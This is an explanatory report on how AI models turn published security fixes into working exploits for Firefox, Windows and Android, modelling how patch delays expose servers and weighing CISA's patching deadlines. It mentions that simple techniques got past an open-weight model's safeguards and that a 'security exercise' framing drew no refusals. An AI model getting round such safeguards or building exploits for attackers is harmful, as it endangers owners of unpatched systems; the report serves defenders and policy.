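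This was easier than building an attack from a patch alone, because some advisories contained a demonstration of the flaw that the agents could follow, and the agents only had to trigger the flaw to succeed. In the example that Ullah and colleagues describe in most detail, the exploit makes a program fail with an error but gives the attacker no control over the machine.

The models of the time also needed a lot of help. OpenAI's o3, then an advanced reasoning model, could not complete the whole process on its own for any CVE. A year later, Anthropic's researchers gave their models little more than a command line and a text editor.

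### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

For their June 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues chose 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each fix, the models received the changed source code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after it. The researchers removed the developers' test for each flaw, which might have shown how to trigger it, and withheld the advisory and the private bug report. The models had no internet access.

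A model first had to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one, to prove it had found the right flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, did this for 14 of the 18 fixes. Its first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40. Opus 4.8, a generally available Anthropic model, did it for 11 fixes, and the older Opus 4.5 for only two.

For a full exploit, the model had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, and the exploit again had to work only on the old version. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and two other models built one each, with Anthropic's safeguards against misuse switched off.

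These times come from the fastest of three attempts on each flaw and appear to assume that all the attempts run in parallel. That is a fair assumption for an attacker who can afford to run many copies of a model at once. But success depended partly on luck. When the researchers repeated the crash test 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on only seven of the 18 flaws.

The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's defences. The models attacked the JavaScript program on its own, but a real attacker would also have to get past the barriers that separate a web page from the rest of the computer.

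The Windows test used 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, all in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had no source code. Each started as an ordinary user on a Windows Server 2025 virtual machine and had to gain the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control. The researchers re-ran every exploit on a fresh machine, and another model checked for cheating.

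Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash the machine within six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. It used eight to gain full control, which cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control, though Opus 4.8 came close. The times exclude about two hours of preparation, in which standard tools turned the program files into something closer to readable code.

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automated update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. So even a well-run patching system is slower than Mythos Preview was in this test.

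Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused a crash through 13 of them. It also gained full control through a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely". A crash in a laboratory is far short of an attack, but administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may need to be more careful.

Many organisations run their own software on Windows Server, so this test is closer to enterprise use than the Firefox one. But all 21 flaws require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. An intruder could use them to take over a server after breaking in some other way.

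### Epoch AI's attacks on six Firefox releases

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested what an attacker could do with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). In the attacks on the complete browser, the model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

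According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), researchers gave GLM 5.3 the current Firefox version, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no further help. The model had to find the useful fixes itself because Mozilla describes them in the public source code as ordinary improvements.

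GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the model, nor the other providers involved blocked any of it.

The $1,000 covers only the final runs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox research, which included early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from scratch might also have to spend some of that, but only once.

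The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so working backwards from fixes was not enough. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, and none worked. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. But it does show that success against one product may not carry over to a similar one.

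GLM 5.3 exploited the vendor patch gap, so even users who had installed every available update were vulnerable. When customers are slow to install a released fix, an attacker has the same information, more time, and usually an advisory as well.

### From Linux fixes to Android phones

Google's Android phones use a modified Linux kernel, and fixes made in Linux can take months to reach them. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tested whether AI could use that delay. They used GPT-5.6, a publicly available OpenAI model, and started with every Linux kernel CVE from January 2024 to September 2026:

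| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| All Linux kernel CVEs in the period | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt memory or leak information | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in an Android version | 152 |
| Triggered by the AI agent from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a verified exploit | 17 |

For each of the 152 candidates, the agent received the fix, the kernel's source code and a virtual Android device. It had no demonstration of the flaw and could not search the web. Its finished app was tested on a fresh virtual device that the agent could not access. To pass, the app had to take full control of that device, switch off one of Android's main security controls and read a secret. A separate model then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

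The median successful exploit, out of 17, took 14.3 hours of agent work, and the median cost was $321. The median exploit worked in nine of ten repeat trials, but one worked in only three of ten and another in only one of ten. Shehada and Qian also adapted nine of the exploits to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

The agent triggered but failed to exploit 21 flaws. It reached a spending limit of $1,250 on 16 of them and gave up on the other five after finding no route to full control. A larger budget would probably have produced more exploits, so the total of 17 is best read as a minimum. People had already published exploits for ten of the 38 flaws, and the agent built its own for seven of those without seeing the published ones.

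Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Google's monthly Android security bulletins, so a company that relied on the bulletins would have had no warning about the other 14. Google had fixed eight combinations of flaw and phone by the end of the study, and those fixes took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to the phone.

### The cost of an exploit

The published prices do not all cover the same things:

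| Experiment | Attempted | Succeeded | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie, 2025 | 841 flaws | 428 reproduced | Not compared here | $2.77 per CVE |
| Anthropic, Firefox | 18 flaws | 8 exploits | Under 1 hour for the first, about 12 for all | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Windows | 21 flaws | 8 exploits | 6 hours for the 18 crashes | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Epoch AI, Firefox | 6 releases | 6 exploits | 12 to 48 hours | About $1,000 per release, plus set-up |
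| *Aftershock*, Android | 152 flaws | 17 exploits | Median of 14.3 agent-hours | Median of $321, or $1,692 with failures |

Estimates of what an exploit costs depend heavily on which expenses are counted. The $321 median in *Aftershock* covers only the flaws that the agent managed to exploit. The 21 unsuccessful runs cost $20,692, more than three times as much as the 17 successful ones. Including those runs and the earlier screening, the project spent $28,770, or $1,692 per exploit. This is the better guide to an attacker's costs, because an attacker can't know in advance which flaws the agent will manage to exploit. Counting all the research on Firefox would similarly raise Epoch AI's figure from about $1,000 to more than $16,000 per release.

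Even the higher figures are low for an exploit that works against many victims. An attacker who spent $1,692 on an exploit and used it on 1,000 unpatched servers would pay less than $2 per server.

Adapting an exploit to other versions of the software would add a little to the cost. Shehada and Qian asked the agent to adapt each of its 17 exploits to a newer build of the same kernel version and to a neighbouring version. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of about $12 for a newer build and $33 for a neighbouring version. A few difficult cases raised the averages to about $65 and $183. If server software behaves similarly, running an unusual version will not protect a customer for long.

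Prices also fall as other companies catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two models on security tasks that both solved every time. The average task cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later.

### Does closed source code help?

Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 21 Windows flaws (38%) even without the source code. With source code, it built exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws (44%). It produced its first crash in 31 minutes on Windows and 12 minutes on Firefox. The targets and the tests for success differed too much for these figures to show how much having the source code helped.

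Keeping source code secret may offer more protection against weaker models. Three of Anthropic's other models built at least one Firefox exploit, but none built a complete Windows exploit. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on closed software, though they expect the threat to grow as AI gets better at turning compiled programs back into readable code.

The difference may be smaller for some enterprise products than for the Windows kernel. Much business software, including large parts of SharePoint and Exchange, runs on Java or Microsoft's .NET. Programs compiled for these platforms normally keep many of the original names and much of the structure, and free tools can turn them back into fairly readable code. An attacker comparing two versions of such a product faces a task somewhere between those in the Firefox and Windows tests.

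Closed source does help with timing, because attackers have no vendor patch gap to use. In an open-source project, omitting the word "security" from a fix's description offers little protection, since GLM 5.3 picked out the relevant Firefox changes anyway. The Linux kernel had more than 200,000 changes in the period Shehada and Qian studied. They estimate that running their first AI filter on all of them, not just those with CVE numbers, would cost about $15,000.

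### What carries over to enterprise servers

The 2026 experiments concentrated on some of the best-defended software in common use. Browsers and modern kernels have several layers of protection against memory errors, so an attacker who finds a flaw still has to get past them. In one of Epoch AI's runs, GLM 5.3 could already change Firefox's memory but still had to get past the browser's other protections before it could read the target file.

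Many server flaws take much less work to exploit. A web application may fail to check whether a user is allowed to do something, as in the Lunary flaw that Ullah and colleagues use as a case study. Once an attacker knows which check is missing, the exploit may be little more than an ordinary request. CVE-Genie is therefore useful evidence about servers despite its age. Its weaker 2025 models reproduced half of a broad sample of flaws for a few dollars each, while GPT-5.6 could trigger only a quarter of the 152 Android candidates. Android's restrictions on apps explain a large part of this difference, but CVE-Genie's agents also often had more information to work with.

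Other server flaws are as hard to exploit as those in a browser. The attacker who tried a public exploit for GitLab's first October flaw on Alpine Linux's custom-built server seems to have had trouble adapting it. AI could make that step easier, as it did for Android, if the attacker can get a copy of the same build.

Attackers also need a working copy of the product to test on. CVE-Genie uses a separate agent to plan the installation because many projects' instructions were wrong or incomplete. A large commercial product may also require a paid licence, a database and several connected servers. But once a group has built that test system, it can reuse the system for every later patch. Attackers therefore have the most reason to build one for products with many customers.

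Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers with a working exploit must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Servers are easier to find and reach than phones or browsers. The Android exploits work only if the victim installs a malicious app, and the Firefox ones only if the victim visits the attacker's page. Attackers can use search engines such as Shodan to find servers on the public internet, then connect to them directly.

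Getting further into an organisation's network is harder to automate. AISI tests this with a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network should be harder to attack. The difficulty of moving through a network may help explain why the dates of first attacks showed no sudden jump by mid-2026.

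### How soon open-weight models catch up

Restricting a powerful model gives defenders time only until somebody releases a similar one. Estimates of that delay for cyber skills mostly fall between four and seven months:

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
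| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM 5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The figure for Epoch AI's index comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models for most of 2025, so the lag shrank in the first half of 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since then, while the best open-weight models have become more capable. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

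The lag between closed and open-weight models is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The second number is larger only because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest defenders will see.

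For exploit building, the delay was about five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. GLM 5.3 followed in August and, according to Lbath and colleagues, built complete exploits for a set of browser flaws at nearly the same rate.

Average lags do not predict when such a jump will come. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a government test, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. GLM 5.3 appeared only a month later and was no larger than its predecessor. Z.ai used the same base model and attributed all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding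 vulnerabilities.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic is a competitor with a commercial interest in this result, but Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals.

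The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it.

Attackers' tools therefore improve while organisations delay patching. Kotzias and colleagues found that server programs stayed vulnerable for an average of seven and a half months. If no public model can exploit a flaw on the day the fix is released, one that can may be free to download before the average server is patched.

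## How does faster exploitation change the exposure window?

If attackers develop exploits in hours instead of days, the exposure of an organisation that patches slowly increases little, because most of its servers would have been unpatched when attacks began anyway. The increase is larger for an organisation that patches within days. Both would be more exposed if attackers exploited more flaws. A simple model gives rough estimates of these effects.

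### A model of exposure

Suppose an organisation patches half of its remaining vulnerable servers every h days. With 100 servers and h = 43, it would have 50 left on day 43, 25 on day 86 and so on. If a working exploit appears on day T after the fix, the share of servers still unpatched is:

2^(−T/h)

Under this steady halving, a server that is unpatched on day T stays that way for another h/ln 2 days on average, or about 1.44 × h. Multiplying this wait by the unpatched share gives the average exposure window per server, with a zero for each server that the organisation patched in time:

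(h/ln 2) × 2^(−T/h) days

On a patch survival curve, this is the area under the curve after day T.

The table compares a slow organisation (h = 43, Verizon's median) with a fast one (h = 3). Many server owners patch more slowly than the slow organisation. The T values of 63 and 5 days are Mandiant's averages for 2018–19 and 2023, and the half-day value is close to the faster laboratory results with AI.

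| Exploit appears | Slow: share unpatched | Slow: average exposure | Fast: share unpatched | Fast: average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 36% | 22 days | Almost none | Almost none |
| Day 5 | 92% | 57 days | 31% | 1.4 days |
| Half a day | 99% | 62 days | 89% | 3.9 days |

### From five days to half a day

If an exploit appears d days sooner, exposure is multiplied by 2^(d/h), where h is the number of days an organisation takes to halve its unpatched systems. When the time to exploit falls from five days to half a day, d is 4.5. That is about a tenth of the slow organisation's 43-day half-life, so its exposure rises by only 7–8%. The fast organisation has a half-life of three days, so its exposure nearly triples.

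Faster exploitation can add little more to the slow organisation's exposure, which had already risen from 22 days to 57 when T fell from 63 days to 5. Even if the exploit appears together with the fix, the exposure cannot exceed 62 days.

The fast organisation's exposure nearly triples, but this adds only 2.5 days per server, compared with 4.3 for the slow one. Fast patching also remains about as useful as before, preventing 56 days of exposure per server when exploits take five days to appear and 58 when they take half a day. However, the fast organisation can no longer expect to patch most of its servers before the exploit appears.

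### Exploit times vary widely

The increase for slow patchers is small because the starting time to exploit is five days, but many exploits take far longer. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites Householder and colleagues' study of 75,807 flaws, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. The median time until the code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91 days.

Putting a mean like that into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of all exploits appear on day 2 and half on day 180, so the mean is 91 days. With T = 91, the formula gives the slow organisation an exposure of 14 days. Its average exposure is actually 32 days, because it is exposed for 60 days to the early exploits and 3 days to the late ones.

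The whole spread of exploit times gives a better estimate of exposure, and Garrity's counts provide it for the 495 flaws that attackers first exploited in the first half of 2026. If attacks are spread evenly within each of his time periods, and the fix comes out with the CVE record, the average exposure per exploited flaw is about 24 days for the slow organisation and 1.1 days for the fast one. If attackers had exploited all 495 flaws on the day of publication, the averages would have been 62 and 4.3 days.

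AI could hurt slow patchers a good deal by bringing forward attacks that now come months after a fix is released, but speeding up attacks that already come within a week would hardly affect them.

That had not happened by mid-2026. The same calculation with VulnCheck's 2025 figures also gives 24 days for the slow organisation, even though the median time to exploitation was longer that year. The larger share of first attacks in the month after publication and the smaller share by publication day cancel out. The number of exploited flaws did grow, at an annual rate about 12% above that of 2025.

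### How many flaws do attackers exploit?

Few published flaws are known to have been exploited. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counted 315,354 published CVEs up to February 2026. CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws listed 1,513, and VulnCheck's listed 4,599.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Attackers had exploited about 1.6% of them by October 2026. The share was 2.4% for a group of 13 large US technology companies and other organisations that includes Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. Recently published flaws had less time to attract attackers, which lowers both shares, though even the newest had almost seven months.

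A broader definition gives a higher figure. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) used data from organisations that detect attacks on networks, including Fortinet, Cisco and the Shadowserver Foundation, and found signs that 13,807 of 237,687 flaws (5.8%) had been exploited. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a similar share, 5%.

| Measure | Share of flaws exploited |
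|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue, to February 2026 | 0.5% |
| VulnCheck's catalogue, to February 2026 | 1.5% |
| Mosk, flaws from January 2024 to March 2026 | 1.6% |
| Cyentia Institute, to May 2024 | 5.8% |

Therefore, 2% is a reasonable round figure for the share of flaws with confirmed attacks. Suppose AI made enough additional flaws worth exploiting to raise that share to 10%. The next table adds up the average exposure over 1,000 flaws that affect the same server. It counts each flaw separately, so two flaws open on the same day count as two days of exposure.

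| Share exploited | Exploit appears | Slow organisation | Fast organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Day 5 | 1,145 days | 27 days |
| 2% | Half a day | 1,231 days | 77 days |
| 10% | Day 5 | 5,723 days | 136 days |
| 10% | Half a day | 6,154 days | 386 days |

The larger share multiplies exposure by five for both organisations. For the slow one, that adds 4,578 days, compared with 86 from faster exploits alone. The two changes together multiply the fast organisation's exposure by 14.

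### Could the exploited share rise that much?

So far, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit has been falling. Garrity found that newly exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of new CVE records in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of exploited flaws had grown by 10% in six months, far more slowly than the number of CVE records. Attackers had exploited flaws found with AI at a similar rate, 14 of the 1,061 he could identify, or 1.3%.

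Organisations can be just as exposed as before even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit falls. If the number of flaws doubles while the exploited share halves, attackers exploit as many flaws as before. The number of exploited flaws therefore matters more than the share, and Mosk has the best evidence on it.

Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. By May 2026, the 13 organisations Mosk tracked were disclosing at least two-thirds more flaws than before the programme. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two-thirds. But the number that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month.

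If exploit code becomes more plentiful but attacks do not, something other than the supply of exploits is probably limiting attackers. Mosk suggests they have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return. If so, making exploits easier to develop would not alone raise the share from 2% to 10%.

These results rule out a doubling of attacks on the 13 organisations' software, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. They also mostly predate the release of GLM 5.3 in August 2026.

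AI agents might also supply the capacity that attackers lack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that AI makes potential targets easier to find and could then probe them for small differences in behaviour that reveal a vulnerable version. If attackers exploit only a few flaws at a time because they lack the staff for this work, agents could let them exploit many more. But if later steps limit them, such as moving through a victim's network unnoticed or collecting a ransom, the share of flaws exploited may stay low for longer.

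### Where the model is too simple

In practice, the share of systems left unpatched does not halve at regular intervals. The 2024–25 curve for Qualys' customers has a long tail, and the area under it gives a first-year exposure of about 66 days if the exploit appears five days after the KEV listing, or about 70 days if it appears half a day after. This 6% increase is close to the model's result for the slow organisation.

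Late exploits give attackers more time on the real curve than in the model. An exploit that appears on day 63 still gives them about 42 days per machine, compared with 22 in the model. Old flaws are still useful to attackers. Cisco Talos' *Don't Swing at Everything* (2026) found that 46% of the known exploited flaws it was tracking in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

Qualys measures cumulative exposure in a similar way and calls it "Risk Mass". Follina, a Windows flaw from 2022, had a total of 33,000 exposure-days, 80% of them outside the initial push to patch. Qualys puts actual exposure at four to five times the median patch time, compared with 1.44 times in the steady-halving model. The slowest servers therefore account for even more of the total than in the model.

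With a zero-day, the exposure window opens before a fix exists, so every server is exposed until the vendor releases one, and for another h/ln 2 days on average afterwards. Mosk cites an estimate that zero-days remain without a patch for a mean of 34 days after somebody detects an attack. Adding those 34 days to the average patching delay gives 96 days of exposure for the slow organisation and 38 for the fast one, so nearly 90% of the fast organisation's exposure comes before it can patch anything. Attackers had working exploits before public disclosure for half of the 52 prominent flaws that Qualys tracked.

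Simply adding the days of exposure before disclosure to those after it exaggerates the danger to a typical organisation. Bilge and Dumitras found, in an older study cited in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, but that the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times afterwards. Exposure before disclosure mainly matters to the few organisations the first attackers target.

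Attackers are selective after disclosure as well. According to the Cyentia Institute, half of all exploited flaws never reach more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reach more than 10%. A mail server on the public internet and a test server on an internal network may be exposed for the same number of days but have very different chances of being attacked. Because most exploited flaws reach so few organisations, AI could also increase attacks without changing the share of flaws exploited, if it lets attackers use each exploit against many more organisations.

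Measuring exposure in days also implies that patching later is always worse, but a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. If attackers reached every unpatched server within hours of building an exploit, patching the next day would be little better than patching the next month. The number of servers compromised would depend mainly on the share still unpatched on day T. When T falls from five days to half a day, that share rises from 92% to 99% for the slow organisation and from 31% to 89% for the fast one. The fast organisation would then lose almost as large a share of its servers as the slow one, despite having about a sixteenth of the slow one's exposure in days.

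### Other models of the race

The closest published model is by Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also assume steady halving, but with an h of about 100 days, based on a 2015 study of patching. They replace the single date T with a curve for the share of flaws that have an exploit by a given day, and they add the time vendors take to write fixes after disclosure. In their model, the share of systems that are both unpatched and exploitable peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

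The policy brief *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022) changes one part of its model at a time. Instant exploits leave 60% more systems exposed on day 100. Installing patches five times faster lowers peak exposure by about 25%, while writing them instantly lowers it by only 13%. Vendors already have a patch ready on the day of disclosure for about 80% of flaws, so writing patches faster saves little time.

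The 60% rise occurs because exploits arrive sooner and more flaws get them. On Lohn and Jackson's curve, about 62% of flaws have an exploit by day 100 and about a fifth never get one, whereas their instant-exploit case gives every flaw an exploit immediately. If a fifth of flaws still never got one, the rise on day 100 would be about 28%. Even their normal case greatly overstates how common exploits are, since Mosk found public exploit code for fewer than 5% of recent flaws. The curve seems to fit flaws that exploit writers have chosen to work on.

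Several models from 2026 treat unpatched flaws as a queue, in which each flaw waits until a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In one example in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI makes discovery, exploitation and patching four times as fast. The average number of open flaws stays the same because defenders keep pace, but four times as many flaws pass through the queue, so successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only attackers use AI, the rate rises to 13.23.

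Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model the number of attackers for each flaw as growing, as it might when an exploit spreads among criminal groups. They find that the expected total number of exploits is finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover and patch flaws. With steady halving, the patching part of that condition requires the number of attackers to grow by less than 1.6% a day for the slow organisation, or less than 26% a day for the fast one. If the condition fails, the total in the model is infinite. No group of attackers can grow forever, so in practice attacks would keep increasing until something other than patching stopped them.

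The simple model also assumes h stays the same however many flaws there are. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) instead gives defenders a limited capacity to patch, so extra flaws wait. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) simulates what happens when AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, but its inputs are synthetic and its results are only a qualitative guide.

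There is some evidence that a heavier load slows patching. When the load on Qualys' customers grew in 2024–25, the share of instances still open on day 28 rose. Assuming steady halving, that rise is equivalent to the halving time, h, increasing from about 15 days to 18.5. Abbasi reports that the number of instances open on day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million over four years, though broader coverage accounts for part of that growth. If a fivefold increase in exploited flaws also lengthened h, exposure would rise more than fivefold.

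## Do mandatory patching deadlines work?

Deadlines probably make organisations patch the most dangerous flaws sooner, but the evidence is thin, partly because governments publish little about who meets the deadlines. The best-documented deadlines are those CISA sets for US federal agencies. In June 2026, CISA cut the usual limit for the most urgent flaws from two weeks to three days.

### The 2026 directive

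A binding operational directive is an order that US federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced two earlier directives, from 2019 and 2021. It exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It covers systems that contractors run for agencies, but Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that a contractor is bound only if its contract requires compliance. One reason CISA gave for the directive is that attackers who use AI may need less time to exploit a flaw after the patch comes out.

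The time limit depends on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE. Each agency has to work out for itself which of its systems are exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

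| System and attack | In KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | Not in KEV, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not automatable | 3 days and check | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 3 days and check | 14 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

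"Check" means the agency must also look for signs of a break-in that happened before it patched. CISA's recommended timetable, which Inside Privacy summarises, starts when the flaw enters the KEV catalogue. In the first two hours, the agency decides whether it needs to check and sets up communications that don't rely on machines an intruder may control. During the first day, staff copy the server's memory, which is lost if the power goes off, and only then install the patch. They analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

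"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be a long way off. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA found that only 1% of the vulnerabilities at one large agency had a three-day limit, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

### Two flaws from October 2026

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the PHP2Shell flaws could give an attacker control of a government web server without a password. A public web server is exposed, the attacker gains total control, and attackers were already using the flaws. With a KEV listing, the deadline is therefore three days, with a check required, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. For a PHP server on an internal network, the deadline is three days, with a check required,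 if attackers can automate the attack, and 14 days if they can't.

CISA set a deadline for these flaws before the new limits took full effect. On 27 October, DiMolfetta reported that agencies had until 29 October, eight days after the PHP team released the fix and 12 days after Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. The new table would probably have required faster patching, because it can set a three-day limit for a flaw on an exposed server even before CISA lists the flaw.

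GitLab's second October flaw was not in the KEV catalogue on 22 October. Assuming the flaw gives an attacker total control, an agency with a public GitLab server would have had three days to patch it if the attack was automatable and 14 days if it wasn't. For an internal server, the agency would have had 60 days if the attack was automatable and until the next upgrade if it wasn't, so it could have left a flaw with the highest possible severity score unpatched for a long time. If CISA later listed the flaw, the limit for the internal server would drop to three days with a check, or to 14 days.

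Much therefore depends on whether attackers can automate an attack, which AI may change. FedRAMP (2026) tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate every exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. If agencies made the same assumption, the bottom row of the table would disappear, and no flaw could wait for an upgrade. The 60% of flaws that CISA expected the large agency to defer would then need patching within 60 days.

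CISA also has to keep supplying the answers for a fast-growing number of CVEs, and NIST has already stopped trying to add details to every CVE record.

### What did the 2021 directive achieve?

BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, created the KEV catalogue and required agencies to fix every flaw in it, generally within 14 days for newer flaws and six months for older ones. CISA's *BOD 22-01* argued that severity scores were a poor way to set priorities, because attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all CVEs and some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws with lower scores. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive did not penalise those that missed the deadlines.

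Bitsight, which rates organisations' security largely by scanning them from the internet, found that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines (Bitsight, 2024). This is consistent with the directive working, but CISA also scans agencies' public systems for flaws and tells them what it finds, which could speed up patching without any deadline. Agencies may also run different software from private companies, or have fewer forgotten servers on the internet.

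The comparison could also understate the effect. Private companies use the KEV catalogue to set their own priorities, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) points out, so the directive may have sped up patching in both groups. A better test would compare how much each group's patching changed after November 2021. That test would still need care because a KEV listing often coincides with news of attacks, and the news alone may prompt administrators to patch.

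The government's compliance data has gaps. CISA tracks agencies' progress on a shared dashboard, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) warns that the dashboard's accuracy depends on the agencies' updates, some of which are manual. Many agencies had also blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans them. The new directive requires agencies to remove those blocks immediately and automate their reports, so evidence on the three-day limit may eventually be better than evidence on the previous limit.

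### Can agencies patch in three days?

CISA's Chris Butera argues that the new system will save agencies work because they can defer minor flaws and spend that time on urgent ones. He says they "cannot afford to take weeks" over systems that attackers can exploit automatically. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck also supports the directive because it concentrates on the few flaws that matter most. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers exploit, so it stands to gain from this approach.

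An external deadline can also help administrators get permission for downtime. The engineer at the Australian health agency who waited five weeks for a reply about a patching slot could have cited a legal deadline. A deadline would help less where a scanner had missed the flaw or another program needed upgrading first.

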